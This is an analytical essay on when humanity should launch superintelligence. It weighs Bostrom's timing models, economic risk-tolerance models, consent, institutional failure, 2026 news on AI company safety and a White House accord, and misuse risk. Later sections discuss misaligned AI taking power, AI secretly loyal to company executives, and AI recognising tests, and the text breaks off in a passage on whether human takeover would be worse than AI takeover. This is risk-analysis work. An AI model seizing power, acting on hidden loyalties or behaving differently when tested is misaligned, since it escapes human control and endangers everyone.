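About 170,000 people die every day. At that rate, nearly 1.9 billion would die during the 30-year wait that gives humanity its best chance in Binder's main example. None of these deaths counts as a loss in his model, because other people are born and humanity carries on. But if an earlier superintelligence would have cured the diseases that killed them, these people would have died because of a delay that made everyone else safer.

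Whether that trade-off is fair depends on whose interests count. On the impersonal view, the lives of possible future people count as well as those of people who exist now. On the person-affecting view, only the interests of people who exist now count in this choice. Nick Bostrom argued for patience from the impersonal view and, 23 years later, for speed from the person-affecting view.

### Why a very long future favours patience

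Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) begins with what looks like an argument for haste. He supposes that an advanced civilisation could settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, which has roughly 10¹³ stars. If each star supported 10¹⁰ people, the region could hold 10²³ people. Delaying settlement by a century would forfeit about that many potential lives, or more than ten trillion a second. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

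Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian who wants the largest possible total of well-being should put safety before speed, because delay forfeits a small part of the future and extinction forfeits all of it. Galaxies last for billions of years. If civilisation could last for one billion, such a utilitarian should accept a delay of 1% of that, or ten million years, to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. In Binder's example, waiting 30 years raises the chance of survival by 16 percentage points.

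This exchange rate depends on how long the future would be. If a hazard of 0.1% a year continued forever, civilisation would last only another 1,000 years on average, and one point would be worth a delay of ten years. Sixteen points would still be worth more than a 30-year delay.

Bostrom did not claim that everyone should reason this way, and in the same paper he considered a utilitarian with a person-affecting view. For such a utilitarian, extinction would be bad because it would cut an average of 40 years from each of six billion lives, a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty or disease. But some people alive in 2003 might also live enormously long lives if the technology arrived in time, and Bostrom thought it unwarranted to put the chance of this below about 1%. This utilitarian would have to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk of people dying of old age before the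 technology arrived, and so would emphasize speed more.

### What the 97% figure means

In his 2026 paper on timing, Bostrom calculates that balance for superintelligence. He puts the average remaining life of people alive today at 40 years, since global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He then assumes that an aligned superintelligence would cure ageing, so that everyone's yearly risk of death would be about 0.07%, the same as a healthy 20-year-old's in a rich country. This gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years.

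If a launch today carries a risk *r* of killing everyone, people alive now can expect (1 − *r*) × 1,400 more years. This is more than 40 years if *r* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

Bostrom's 97% risk is the break-even point between launching today and never launching, for somebody who cares only about expected years of life. He does not say that a risk this high is acceptable. The figure leaves out the option of launching later, most people's reluctance to gamble with their lives, and who gains and who loses. His later models include some of these, but he says that even those models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

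The figure also depends heavily on assuming that superintelligence would cure ageing. If superintelligence only raised average remaining life from 40 years to 60, the break-even risk would be 33%.

One critic of the paper found a disturbing implication in a footnote, where Bostrom says that the risk could stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. A plan with a 97% chance of killing everyone then scores the same as one that is certain to kill 97% of people and gives the rest 1,400 years each. Most people would find the second plan monstrous, even though it guarantees survivors who could rebuild. Bostrom replied that killing people may differ morally from letting a technology go ahead, and that the second plan leaves people with very unequal lives. Both replies are reasonable, but they imply that expected years of life are a poor guide to what is right.

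### Three and a half months or thirty years

Bostrom next lets people choose the launch date. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ = 1/40 before the launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. As in Binder's model, the risk starts at *r*₀ and safety research lowers it at a proportional rate *a*.

Suppose the starting risk is 20% and *a* is 10% a year. Another year of research removes about two percentage points of risk, which is worth 2% of 1,400 years, or 28 years of expected life. People who wait also live through the year itself, which brings the gain to 29. Against this, each person has a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch and missing the 1,120 years that it offers on average. That costs 28 years. Waiting is barely worthwhile, and it stops being worthwhile when

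ar + m₁ = m₀(1 − r)

Solving for the date gives Bostrom's formula:

t = (1/a) ln[r₀(m₀ + a) / (m₀ − m₁)]

With these numbers, the best wait is about 3.5 months, and the risk at launch is 19.4%. When the aim is humanity's survival and the background hazard is 0.1% a year, the best wait is about 30 years, and the risk at launch is about 1%.

The two calculations are almost the same except for the yearly risk. A person in Bostrom's model has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, 25 times the risk humanity faces in Binder's example. Putting 2.5% into Binder's formula would raise his threshold from 1% to 20%, and he too would recommend launching at once. An 80-year-old woman who dies during the wait loses everything superintelligence could have given her, but her death does not reduce humanity's chance of survival.

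The 2.5% death rate is too high for this purpose, however. Bostrom chose it because a constant rate of 2.5% gives an average of 40 more years of life, but real death rates start low and climb steeply in old age. Only deaths during the wait count against waiting. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.76% of a world population of about 8.2 billion. With that rate in the formula, the best wait is about 11 years, and the risk at launch is about 6%. The true best wait is somewhat shorter, because the people alive today would die at a higher rate as they aged. The person-affecting view still implies an earlier launch than the impersonal view, but the gap is much smaller than the one between 3.5 months and 30 years.

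Failing institutions have a modest effect on this date unless they are very dangerous. Adding a background hazard of 0.1% a year to the actual death rate shortens the best wait from about 11 years to 10, while adding 1% a year would shorten it to about three.

### Impatience, better lives and the worst-off

Other values move the date in both directions. The table adds three of Bostrom's refinements one at a time, assuming a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year. The last column uses the actual death rate instead of his.

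| What people alive now want | Best wait, 2.5% die each year | Best wait, 0.76% die each year |
|---|---|---|
| The most expected years of life | 3.5 months | 11 years |
| The same, with future years discounted at 3% | 2.4 years | 14 years |
| The same, with life after launch twice as good | None | 2 years |
| The same, with mild risk aversion | 11 months | 5 years |

Discounting means valuing a year of life less the further away it is. At 3% a year, a year of life 50 years from now counts less than a quarter as much as a year now. The centuries that superintelligence might add then lose most of their value, while the risk of dying at launch still counts in full, so discounting favors waiting longer.

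If life would also be twice as good after the launch, impatience instead favors an earlier launch, because people want the better life soon. But at Bostrom's death rate, nobody should launch at a risk above about 35%, however good life would become, because a better future also gives people a stronger reason not to risk losing it.

Risk aversion here means that an extra decade matters more to somebody who would otherwise live 30 more years than to somebody who would live 1,000. Bostrom takes his main value for it, 0.26, from research in health economics. This is very mild risk aversion, since a person with it would accept a 40% chance of dying immediately to double their remaining life. Bostrom remarks that few people would take such a bet at a 50% chance of death, and many would surely refuse it at 40%. When the choice is between 40 more years and 1,400, the mild value lowers the break-even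 risk only from 97% to 93%. For somebody who would accept at most a 10% chance of death to double their remaining life, the break-even risk falls to about 42%.

People also differ in how much they lose by waiting. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects after the launch, so that person loses almost nothing by waiting the first years. Somebody with a 10% chance of dying each year does best with an immediate launch if the risk is below about 50%. Bostrom points out that a prioritarian, who gives extra weight to benefits for the worst-off, will tend to favour an earlier date, because the old and the ill have little time left and people in poverty have less to lose. Poor countries have younger populations, but people there still have fewer years ahead of them on average.

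A different idea of who is worst off reverses this. If a full life is about 70 years and more adds little, the young have the strongest claim, because a failed launch could take away years that the old have already had. Bostrom rejects this idea, citing a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would trade at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value staying alive, but little evidence about the value of living beyond 1,000 years.

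Ordinary medicine could change the date more than any of these refinements. Bostrom says that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait 50 years, since most people alive today could still expect to be alive then. He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, and one online critic calls this a serious omission. The criticism is fair, because the urgency comes almost entirely from the assumption that people will otherwise die at the usual ages.

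### How much risk economic growth is worth

Economists have asked a related question about income instead of length of life. In the working paper *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones of Stanford supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year and that each year of using it carries a 1% chance of human extinction. He asks how long people should keep using it.

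His answer depends on how much a year of life is worth compared with a year's consumption. He puts this ratio at about six for the average American ($250,000 to $40,000). The ratio rises as people get richer, because they gain less from another television and more from staying alive to enjoy what they have. People should stop when the ratio reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which is ten in this example.

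How soon they get there depends on a second number that economists call risk aversion, which applies to consumption rather than years of life. At a value of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The ratio then rises so slowly that people should run the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a total risk of 33%. At a value of 2, well-being has an upper limit, and people should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of 4%. At a value of 3, the total risk is only 2%.

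Jones made up the 1% yearly risk for illustration. If it is 2%, growth divided by risk is five, which is below six, so even the people most willing to gamble should not use the AI at all. The total risk they should accept falls from 33% to zero.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider a single gamble. Either AI kills everyone at once, or consumption grows by as much as 30% a year instead of 1.75%. With a 3% discount rate, they find that a planner acting for humanity would tolerate a 45% risk of extinction if risk aversion is 1. At 1.5 the tolerable risk is 0.28%, and at 2 it is about 0.001%. (Their text gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but their table has a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28%.)

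The smallest of these numbers result largely from an assumption about how valuable it is to be alive. The results correspond to present consumption of about 47,000 times the minimum a person needs to survive. At a risk aversion of 2, this makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, whereas Jones uses six years. The table repeats the calculation with his ratio.

| Risk aversion | Tolerable risk, Growiec and Prettner | Same model, with a year of life worth six years' consumption |
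|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

Tolerance for risk still falls sharply as risk aversion rises, but not to zero. An 8% risk is far more than any safety regulator would allow, but less than many estimates of the danger of launching superintelligence with present methods.

These results mostly concern the benefit of greater wealth rather than longer life, which is why they seem to contradict Bostrom's. People who already live comfortably gain little from being 50 times richer, but they might gain a great deal from another thousand healthy years. Jones also makes an exception for longer life, writing that lower mortality is a gain "in the same units" as existential risk and can make large risks acceptable even to cautious people. The economists' lower figures are therefore more relevant for anyone who doubts that superintelligence would greatly lengthen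 life.

### Children and people not yet born

Many people would give up some years of their own lives for their children. Bostrom thinks such concern for others roughly cancels out. A grandmother may want a later, safer launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they may want an earlier one for hers.

Critics in online discussions of the paper reply that people also want humanity to continue after everyone they know is dead. A model that counts only the welfare of existing people leaves out this wish, even though existing people hold it. One critic compared the result to advice for somebody who doesn't mind killing others to stay alive. The comparison is unfair to the person-affecting view, which gives everybody alive equal weight and which many people hold for unselfish reasons. But the underlying objection is sound, because caring about existing people should include caring about what they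 want for the future.

It is hard to tell how strongly people want the interests of future generations to count. Governments plan to contain nuclear waste for centuries, which suggests some concern for people not yet born. But they also spend far more on the living than on the distant future, and run up debts that later generations will have to pay.

Even a weak concern would change the date considerably. On Bostrom's assumptions, waiting ten years instead of 3.5 months would reduce the expected years of people alive today by about 9%. It would also raise humanity's chance of success from 81% to 92%, about three-quarters of the improvement from a 30-year wait. At the actual death rate, the ten-year wait would increase their expected years from 1,120 to around 1,200, because the launch becomes safer faster than they die. In this example, the two views therefore agree about most of the first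 decade and differ mainly on the second and third.

That agreement depends on research cutting the risk by 10% a year. If research cut it by only 1% a year, waiting 79 years would be best for humanity's survival, while people alive now would do best with an immediate launch.

### If AI inherited the future

The case for patience in *Astronomical Waste* treats extinction as the loss of everything to come. The writer Matthew Barnett objects that human extinction caused by AI might not mean losing everything. His forum post *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* contrasts it with a large enough asteroid impact, which could kill everyone and also prevent complex life from evolving again and spreading through the universe. An AI that destroyed humanity would still exist afterwards.

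Barnett argues that such an AI could build a vast civilisation of its own, whose members might be conscious and live well. A utilitarian who counts all well-being equally would then need a further reason to care whether humans or AIs lived those lives. Barnett suspects that the usual case for delay relies on a preference for the human species, which is not a utilitarian premise. He agrees that extinction would be terrible for the people alive at the time. But their interest in longer and healthier lives counts too, and they could die during a long delay.

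He identifies a gap in Bostrom's 2003 argument. Bostrom's definition of existential risk there refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", so a flourishing civilisation of AIs need not be an existential catastrophe by that definition. Anyone who appeals to the argument has to explain why a future run by misaligned AI would be worth much less.

A utilitarian can answer that the AI might not be conscious, or might have no interest in creating minds that enjoy their lives. For example, a superintelligence that turned the universe into paper clips would produce no well-being. Barnett replies that nobody has good evidence about what AI civilisations would value, and that they could turn out better than human ones. That uncertainty does not make an AI future and a human one equally good.

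Waiting can also be worthwhile on a fairly generous view of AI successors. If a future under misaligned AI would be worth half as much as a good human one, the best wait in Binder's main example would fall from 30 years to about 23. At 90% as much, it would be about seven years, and it would nearly disappear only at around 95%. So Barnett's objection defeats the impersonal case for delay only if AI would use the future almost as well as people would.

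Supporters of delay could also accept his description and still favor delay. Most people are not utilitarians, and wanting one's own species to survive is no stranger than wanting one's own family to survive. But supporters who took this position could no longer claim that impartial concern for all well-being settles the question.

### Who has agreed to the gamble

Bostrom compares creating superintelligence to risky surgery, but surgeons ask for their patients' consent before operating. Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent in his paper. He grants that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population is a reasonable condition for what he calls the most momentous action in human history.

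Häggström also doubts that people want what the models assume. He suspects that most people would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000, and would reject the question as absurd. Someone who favours building superintelligence sooner could answer that people are confused about their own interests. Häggström calls this paternalism, and he does not favour a form of it that offers longer life at a 95% risk of killing everyone.

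His guess about public opinion is plausible but not based on a survey, and people might refuse because they don't believe in the thousand years. Bostrom notes that people's stated preferences can differ from their interests for this sort of reason, since they disagree about how risky AI is and how good life would be afterwards. Better information might therefore change their answer in either direction. The proper response is to inform people and ask them again, as informed consent requires.

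A harder problem is that people haven't all consented to delay either. A dying man who would take the gamble has not agreed to wait 11 years for other people's safety. Häggström's condition protects people from a danger that others would impose on them, and many moral traditions treat imposing a danger as more serious than failing to rescue someone. But a majority vote protects them imperfectly. If 60% of the world voted to launch, more than three billion people who opposed it or expressed no view would still face the risk, and children and future generations would have no vote.

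Without any such procedure, a few people will probably decide. Growiec and Prettner expect them to be political leaders or the heads of AI companies, whose careers suggest an unusually low aversion to risk and who may feel that competition leaves them no choice. If a year of life is worth six years' consumption, a leader whose risk aversion is 1 would accept a 59% chance of extinction, while citizens whose risk aversion is 2 would accept only 8%. No existing body could put the question to the whole world. If governments answered for their citizens, the decision would be left to the same institutions whose failures lead some people to want superintelligence soon.

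## Correcting for institutions that affect both risks

The main objection to treating institutional failure as a reason to hurry is that the same institutions would build superintelligence, regulate it and decide what to do with it. Governments that let an arms treaty lapse would have to agree on how to test a superintelligence, and officials who spent too little on pandemic defences would set the budget for inspecting AI companies. Anyone who raises their estimate of the background hazard because they think badly of institutions should therefore also reconsider their other estimates, including the risk from superintelligence.

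Bad institutions could make a launch today more dangerous, because a company racing its competitors may skip safety checks when no regulator stops it. They could also slow safety progress, since a year of waiting makes AI little safer if companies spend it making AI more capable. Even an AI that does exactly what its owner wants could endanger everyone if nobody can restrain the owner.

### Changing all the numbers together

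People using Binder's timing model can easily raise the yearly hazard but forget to change the launch risk and the rate of safety progress. The table changes them in stages. The numbers are illustrative, and the top row is the main example from earlier.

| What bad institutions affect | Yearly hazard | Risk of launching today | Safety progress a year | Best wait | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
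| Nothing | 0.1% | 20% | 10% | 30 years | 96% |
| Hazard only | 1% | 20% | 10% | 8 years | 84% |
| Hazard and launch risk | 1% | 50% | 10% | 17 years | 77% |
| Hazard and safety progress | 1% | 20% | 2% | None | 80% |
| All three | 1% | 50% | 2% | 20 years | 54% |

Counting only the danger that bad institutions add while humanity waits shortens the best wait before launching superintelligence from 30 years to 8. If bad institutions also raise the launch risk and slow safety progress, the best wait is about 20 years, so this correction weakens the case for haste.

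But it also weakens the case for waiting. When all three numbers are bad, launching today gives a 50% chance of success, and waiting 20 years raises it only to 54%. If safety research still cut the risk by 10% a year, a 17-year wait would raise the chance from 50% to 77%. And if bad institutions slow safety research but leave the launch risk at 20%, there is no reason to wait, because with a hazard of 1% and safety progress of 2% a year, waiting helps only if launching today carries a risk above one third.

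The two risks also need not rise and fall together. The launch risk depends mostly on a few companies and the governments that oversee them, while much of the background hazard comes from laboratories and armies elsewhere, so a careful company could exist in a world of reckless nuclear powers. The objection is most convincing when one body is responsible for both kinds of danger. The US government, for example, commands a nuclear arsenal and has authority over most of the leading AI companies.

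### How companies and Washington handled AI in 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he said neither company was acting responsibly. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he worried that as pressure grew, having to race would force a company to cut corners or skip steps in its oversight. Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* reports that he thought Anthropic's efforts were sincere, but that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people unless governments intervened or all the companies slowed down together.

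Anthropic's Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Anthropic's stated policy is to put safety before speed when the two conflict. Coxon had worked there for only four months, so he had seen little of how the company behaves under pressure. But he left before any of his shares vested, so it is hard to dismiss his warning as an attempt to raise the company's value.

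David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI and explained why in an essay in *The Atlantic*, had more experience of how his company works. In his three and a half years there, he oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. He complained that OpenAI releases systems and then strengthens the safeguards when problems emerge, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Days earlier, it had cancelled the release of a model that failed internal safety tests.

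Robinson wants AI companies to learn from nuclear engineering and aviation, where engineers try to ensure that no single fault or human error can cause a disaster. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* (2026) points out that those industries learned their methods from accidents that killed thousands of people. AI companies can copy the methods, but they cannot safely learn about superintelligence from accidents.

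Coxon's warning is mainly a reason to expect a higher launch risk, since a company that skips checks will miss faults. Robinson's warning is also a reason to expect slow safety progress, since a company that strengthens its safeguards only after something goes wrong may learn very little by waiting through a year without incidents.

The US government first responded to such warnings with hostility. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for slower development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX supported him, and Altman asked the government to help with international coordination. Two days later President Trump called the idea that AI could destroy humanity a "HOAX", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

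Vice President JD Vance was more measured. He accepted that AI carries risks, but CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) quotes him as saying that companies begging for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". This suspicion is reasonable. The Indian Express' opinion article *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction* notes that the people issuing the warnings are in the race themselves and have a commercial interest in the rules. But that is a reason for governments to write the rules without letting the companies dictate them, rather than to have no rules.

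Trump also argued that restraint would help China. Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims 'sick conspiracy' on AI benefits China, touts US regulatory power* reports that China's foreign ministry replied by warning against "fear-mongering" and "malicious competition". The reply was far from an offer to slow down, but it gave Washington something to test in talks.

The administration had changed its approach by the end of the month. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a one-page accord. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists its four commitments. Each company will adopt controls to stop models from accessing systems they should not, set up an internal team to check those controls, hire an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee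 the results.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to The Korea Times' *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate* (2026). On the day he signed it, he also promised to "never stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord states only that turning the commitments into law "may make sense" over time, as quoted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

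On 3 December the companies and a new government task force agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company will form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December, and have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

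In under three months, the government went from calling the danger a hoax to agreeing on a timetable for audits. This is some evidence that a hostile administration can respond to warnings. But none of the four commitments lets an outsider stop a launch or requires a company to slow down. The audits might speed up safety progress by finding faults that a company would have missed, though they would do less to reduce the pressure to race that worried Coxon.

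Other institutions have gone further. Crowell & Moring reports that Illinois requires safety audits and that California has passed laws for validating AI auditors. Congress is considering a federal bill with similar requirements, the FRONTIER Act, but CBS News said in September that Congress was unlikely to act soon because it had passed little significant legislation all year. The federal government can move quickly against a company when it wants to, as it did when it temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models. But ABC News mentions the ban as part of a wider quarrel between the administration and Anthropic, so the ban is better evidence of the government's power than of its willingness to use it for safety.

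An institution can also hinder safety while doing its ordinary job. Plaintiffs have brought antitrust suits over AI companies' alleged coordination to slow development. Antitrust law protects customers from companies that agree not to compete, but here it might discourage an agreement that would make everyone safer.

All of this evidence comes from one country over a few months. It makes a high launch risk more believable, but it isn't enough to distinguish a 20% risk from a 50% risk. It is even weaker evidence about the background hazard, because a government can be careless about AI and still be careful with its nuclear weapons.

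### Dangers that remain if the AI is aligned

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the basic danger of superintelligence is the power it confers, whether people or machines wield it. He imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking an AI to design a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. A well-aligned commercial system would refuse. But armies and some developers of open models will want systems with fewer restrictions, and people can also strip the restrictions from an existing model. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that it cost only a few hundred dollars to retrain an open model to be far more helpful with making pandemic pathogens.

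Some people would make such a request. In the 1990s, Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits, tried to bring about an apocalypse and killed dozens of people in several attacks with sarin and other weapons. Its leaders had money and some scientists, and with better advice they might have killed far more.

Nielsen's argument applies even if every AI obeys its owner. Knowledge that leads to new medicines is often closely related to knowledge that leads to new weapons. Once one organisation has built a superintelligence, others will probably learn to build their own for less money, and some of the owners will be hostile or careless. If there is an inexpensive way to kill nearly everyone, which he calls a "recipe for ruin", one of these owners may find it and use it. Only institutions that can control access to dangerous technology, or defend people against it, would prevent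 this.

If Nielsen is right, an aligned superintelligence that arrives under weak institutions could raise the background hazard. This is a problem for anyone who wants superintelligence to protect people from bad government, because they expect it to remove most of that hazard.

Nielsen's argument depends on a strong form of Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, in which the destructive technology is cheap and easy to make. Nielsen thinks this is likely, but says an acquaintance he respects enormously considers it extremely unlikely, and neither of them can prove their view. Superintelligence would also help defenders, which is another reason to doubt the argument. If the first organisation to build it used its lead to develop vaccines and sensors, those defences might be in place before the cultist asked for his virus.

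Nielsen replies that defending can cost far more than attacking. Anyone can start a fire for free, yet the United States spent about $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still lost $55 billion to fires. The example supports his point about cost, but it also shows that a society can live with a cheap means of destruction once it has good defences. People have had millennia to develop those defences against fire, however.

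He also argues that alignment research can bring the danger closer. Christiano's method of training chatbots on human feedback made ChatGPT polite enough to become a very successful product, and that success helped start a race for superintelligence. Such research makes each system safer but may leave less time before the launch. The argument seems weaker for research that doesn't improve a product, such as finding tests that an AI can't recognise as tests.

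Waiting reduces the danger Nielsen describes only if people use the time to improve the institutions that will have to control access and organise defences. Suppose that even an aligned superintelligence has a 30% chance of leading to catastrophe through the people who use it, whenever it is launched. The chance of success would then fall from 50% to 35% for launching today, and from 54% to 38% for waiting 20 years. Because the chance falls by the same proportion for every date, the best date would not change.

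A single organisation could avert the danger by getting superintelligence first and stopping everyone else from building it, but then a small group would rule.

### Repairing institutions first

So far, the choice has been between launching now and waiting under institutions that never improve. A third option is to spend some years repairing them and then decide when to launch. Take the worst row of the first table, with a 50% launch risk, a hazard of 1% a year and safety progress of 2% a year. Suppose, again for illustration, that an attempt at repair takes five years, that safety research makes no progress in that time, and that a successful attempt cuts the hazard to 0.2% a year and raises safety progress to 10% a year.

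The chance of surviving the five years is exp(−0.05), or about 95%. After a successful repair, the best plan is to wait another 32 years, until the launch risk is about 2%. That plan has a 92% chance of success, measured from the day the repair is complete. The overall chance of success is 0.951 × 0.919, or about 87%, compared with 54% for the best plan without repair.

If the attempt fails, people have spent five years in danger for nothing, and their chance of success falls from 54.4% to 51.8%. If *p* is the probability that the repair works, the attempt is worthwhile when

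87.4p + 51.8(1 − p) > 54.4

This is true if *p* is above about 7.5%, so someone could think reform will probably fail and still have good reason to try it.

The answer is very different if launching today is fairly safe. The next table changes only the starting risk.

| Risk of launching today | Best plan without repair | If repair succeeds | If repair fails | Chance of repair needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
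| 5% | 95% | 92% | 90% | Never worthwhile |
| 10% | 90% | 90% | 86% | 94% |
| 20% | 80% | 89% | 76% | 30% |
| 50% | 54% | 87% | 52% | 7.5% |

If the launch risk is 5%, attempting the repair is a mistake even if it is certain to succeed, because the harm expected from the five dangerous years outweighs anything better institutions could gain. A repair that is certain to succeed breaks even at a launch risk of about 10%. The difference between a 20% and a 50% launch risk mattered little in the main example, but it matters a great deal here, because at 20% the repair needs a 30% chance of success to be worth attempting.

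But someone who puts the launch risk at 5% may be thinking only of misalignment. Suppose Nielsen's danger adds a 30% chance of catastrophe after an aligned launch, and a successful repair would cut that to 10%. Launching now would then give a 66.5% chance of lasting success, and a successful repair would raise that to 82%. Attempting the repair is worthwhile if it has more than about a 17% chance of working. So confidence in alignment isn't enough to justify skipping the repair.

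The example is too pessimistic in assuming that safety research stops completely. If research continued at 2% a year, then with a 50% launch risk, attempting the repair would not lower the chance of survival, because the best plan without repair already includes a 20-year wait, and people could use the first five years to improve their institutions.

The example is too optimistic in assuming that AI gets no more dangerous during those years. If companies kept racing and the launch risk rose from 50% to 70%, the repair would need about a 25% chance of success, roughly the same as a 15-year attempt with the risk held at 50%. The example also assumes that nobody launches a superintelligence before the repair is finished.

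### Whether repair can come soon enough

Nielsen gives a historical reason for hope. People in 5,000 BC would probably have expected ruin if they had heard that individuals would one day have 1,000 times as much destructive power, but their descendants developed the rule of law, democracy and the separation of powers. He also notes that the US military has never staged a coup, despite its enormous power.

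A recent example is more encouraging because people acted before any disaster. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in existing organisms, and some scientists believe that immune systems would fail to recognise them. In 2024, many of the researchers who had been working towards creating them published a warning in *Science* and publicly abandoned the work. They did this without a new treaty or a world government, but they were a small group with little money at stake, whereas AI companies have investors and rivals.

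Some repairs would help even without an agreement to slow AI. Governments could control the equipment that makes DNA and have companies screen orders for dangerous viral sequences. These measures would reduce the danger from engineered pandemics whether or not anyone builds superintelligence. Nielsen favours this kind of work, and thinks people should build up defences and good governance outside the AI companies instead of making those companies more central. He admits he doesn't have a complete plan.

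The main argument against repairing institutions is that there may not be enough time. The rule of law took thousands of years to develop, and Christiano thinks AI could take over AI research in anywhere from months to several years. Experts can also misjudge a new technology until it arrives. Admiral William Leahy, a senior military adviser, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. If people recognise the danger only after a superintelligence exists, a five-year reform programme will start too late.

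Governments have also been slow to respond to AI. Crowell & Moring notes that President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies in 2023. Three years later, with much more powerful models, the federal government again relied on voluntary commitments. Agreement between states looks even harder because, according to the Indian Express, countries would have to trust one another just when each has the strongest reason not to.

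These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could repair the world's institutions in five years. A narrower repair looks more feasible and could achieve nearly as much. In the example with a 50% launch risk, a reform that made safety progress five times as fast but left the background hazard at 1% a year would give a 73% chance of success. Cutting the hazard to a fifth while leaving safety progress at 2% a year would give the same result, because the chance of success from the time of the reform depends only on the ratio between the two rates.

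However, the two reforms would lead to very different launch dates. If the reform sped up safety research, the best date would be 22 years from now, including the five years of repair. If it lowered the hazard but research stayed slow, the best date would be 90 years from now, and nobody could count on companies and governments to wait that long. The narrower repair would give auditors the power to stop a launch and make companies spend the wait on safety work, but leave relations between the nuclear powers as bad as they are. It would need about a 13% chance of success to be worth trying.

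## Comparing outcomes by who ends up in control

An auditor with the power to stop a launch could keep a dangerous superintelligence out of use, but would not decide who controls a safe one. In the calculations so far, an aligned launch has mostly counted as a success. But people could survive such a launch and then live under a permanent dictator, or in a rich society that no longer needs them and ignores what they want. They might also survive a misaligned launch, under AI rulers that have no reason to kill them. Each of these outcomes would be an existential catastrophe if it permanently deprived humanity of most of its potential.

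### An obedient AI needs someone to obey

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) describes a dilemma about alignment. A misaligned AI far more capable than people might take power for itself, while an aligned one would do what its operators want, which might be to rule everyone else. Nobody can use an AI to set up a dictatorship unless it reliably obeys them, so better alignment makes an AI takeover less likely and a human takeover more feasible.

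In the main example, launching today carries a 20% risk of misalignment. If one in five aligned launches ends in a dictatorship, a launch today has a 64% chance of leaving power widely shared and a 16% chance of producing a dictator. After a 30-year wait, the chances are 77% and 19%. Safer AI makes a dictatorship about 3 percentage points more likely, because fewer systems escape their owners, but it makes widely shared power about 13 points more likely. The dilemma is therefore a poor reason to stop alignment research. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't conclude that the research should stop either. They think some kinds of alignment need not help a tyrant, although many current techniques plausibly would.

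A dictator today needs many people's help. Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. Someone with a large enough AI workforce would need far fewer people, and so would have fewer to persuade. A government might train military AI to obey its leader instead of the law. A company might sell the army AI systems that are secretly loyal to the company's executives. Hadshar also thinks that power could become extremely concentrated without a coup, according to Qureshi's introduction to an interview with her.

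A dictatorship that controlled superintelligence could last much longer than past dictatorships. Strikes wouldn't hurt a ruler whose economy ran without workers, and an uprising would have little chance against an automated army. AI systems could also keep enforcing the ruler's wishes after the ruler died.

Hadshar doesn't regard any of this as inevitable. Most of today's powerful people would lose from it, so they have reason to resist. Competition might keep several companies at about the same level, and developers could train AI to follow the law and check it for hidden loyalties. A would-be dictator might also hesitate to rely on an AI that could act against him.

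### Whether a human ruler would be worse

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he calls a rough research note, Davidson (2025) leans towards the view that a human takeover would be worse. Most writing on AI risk treats an AI takeover as the worst case. Davidson starts from how today's AI models behave, and finds them more patient, honest and selfless than most humans.

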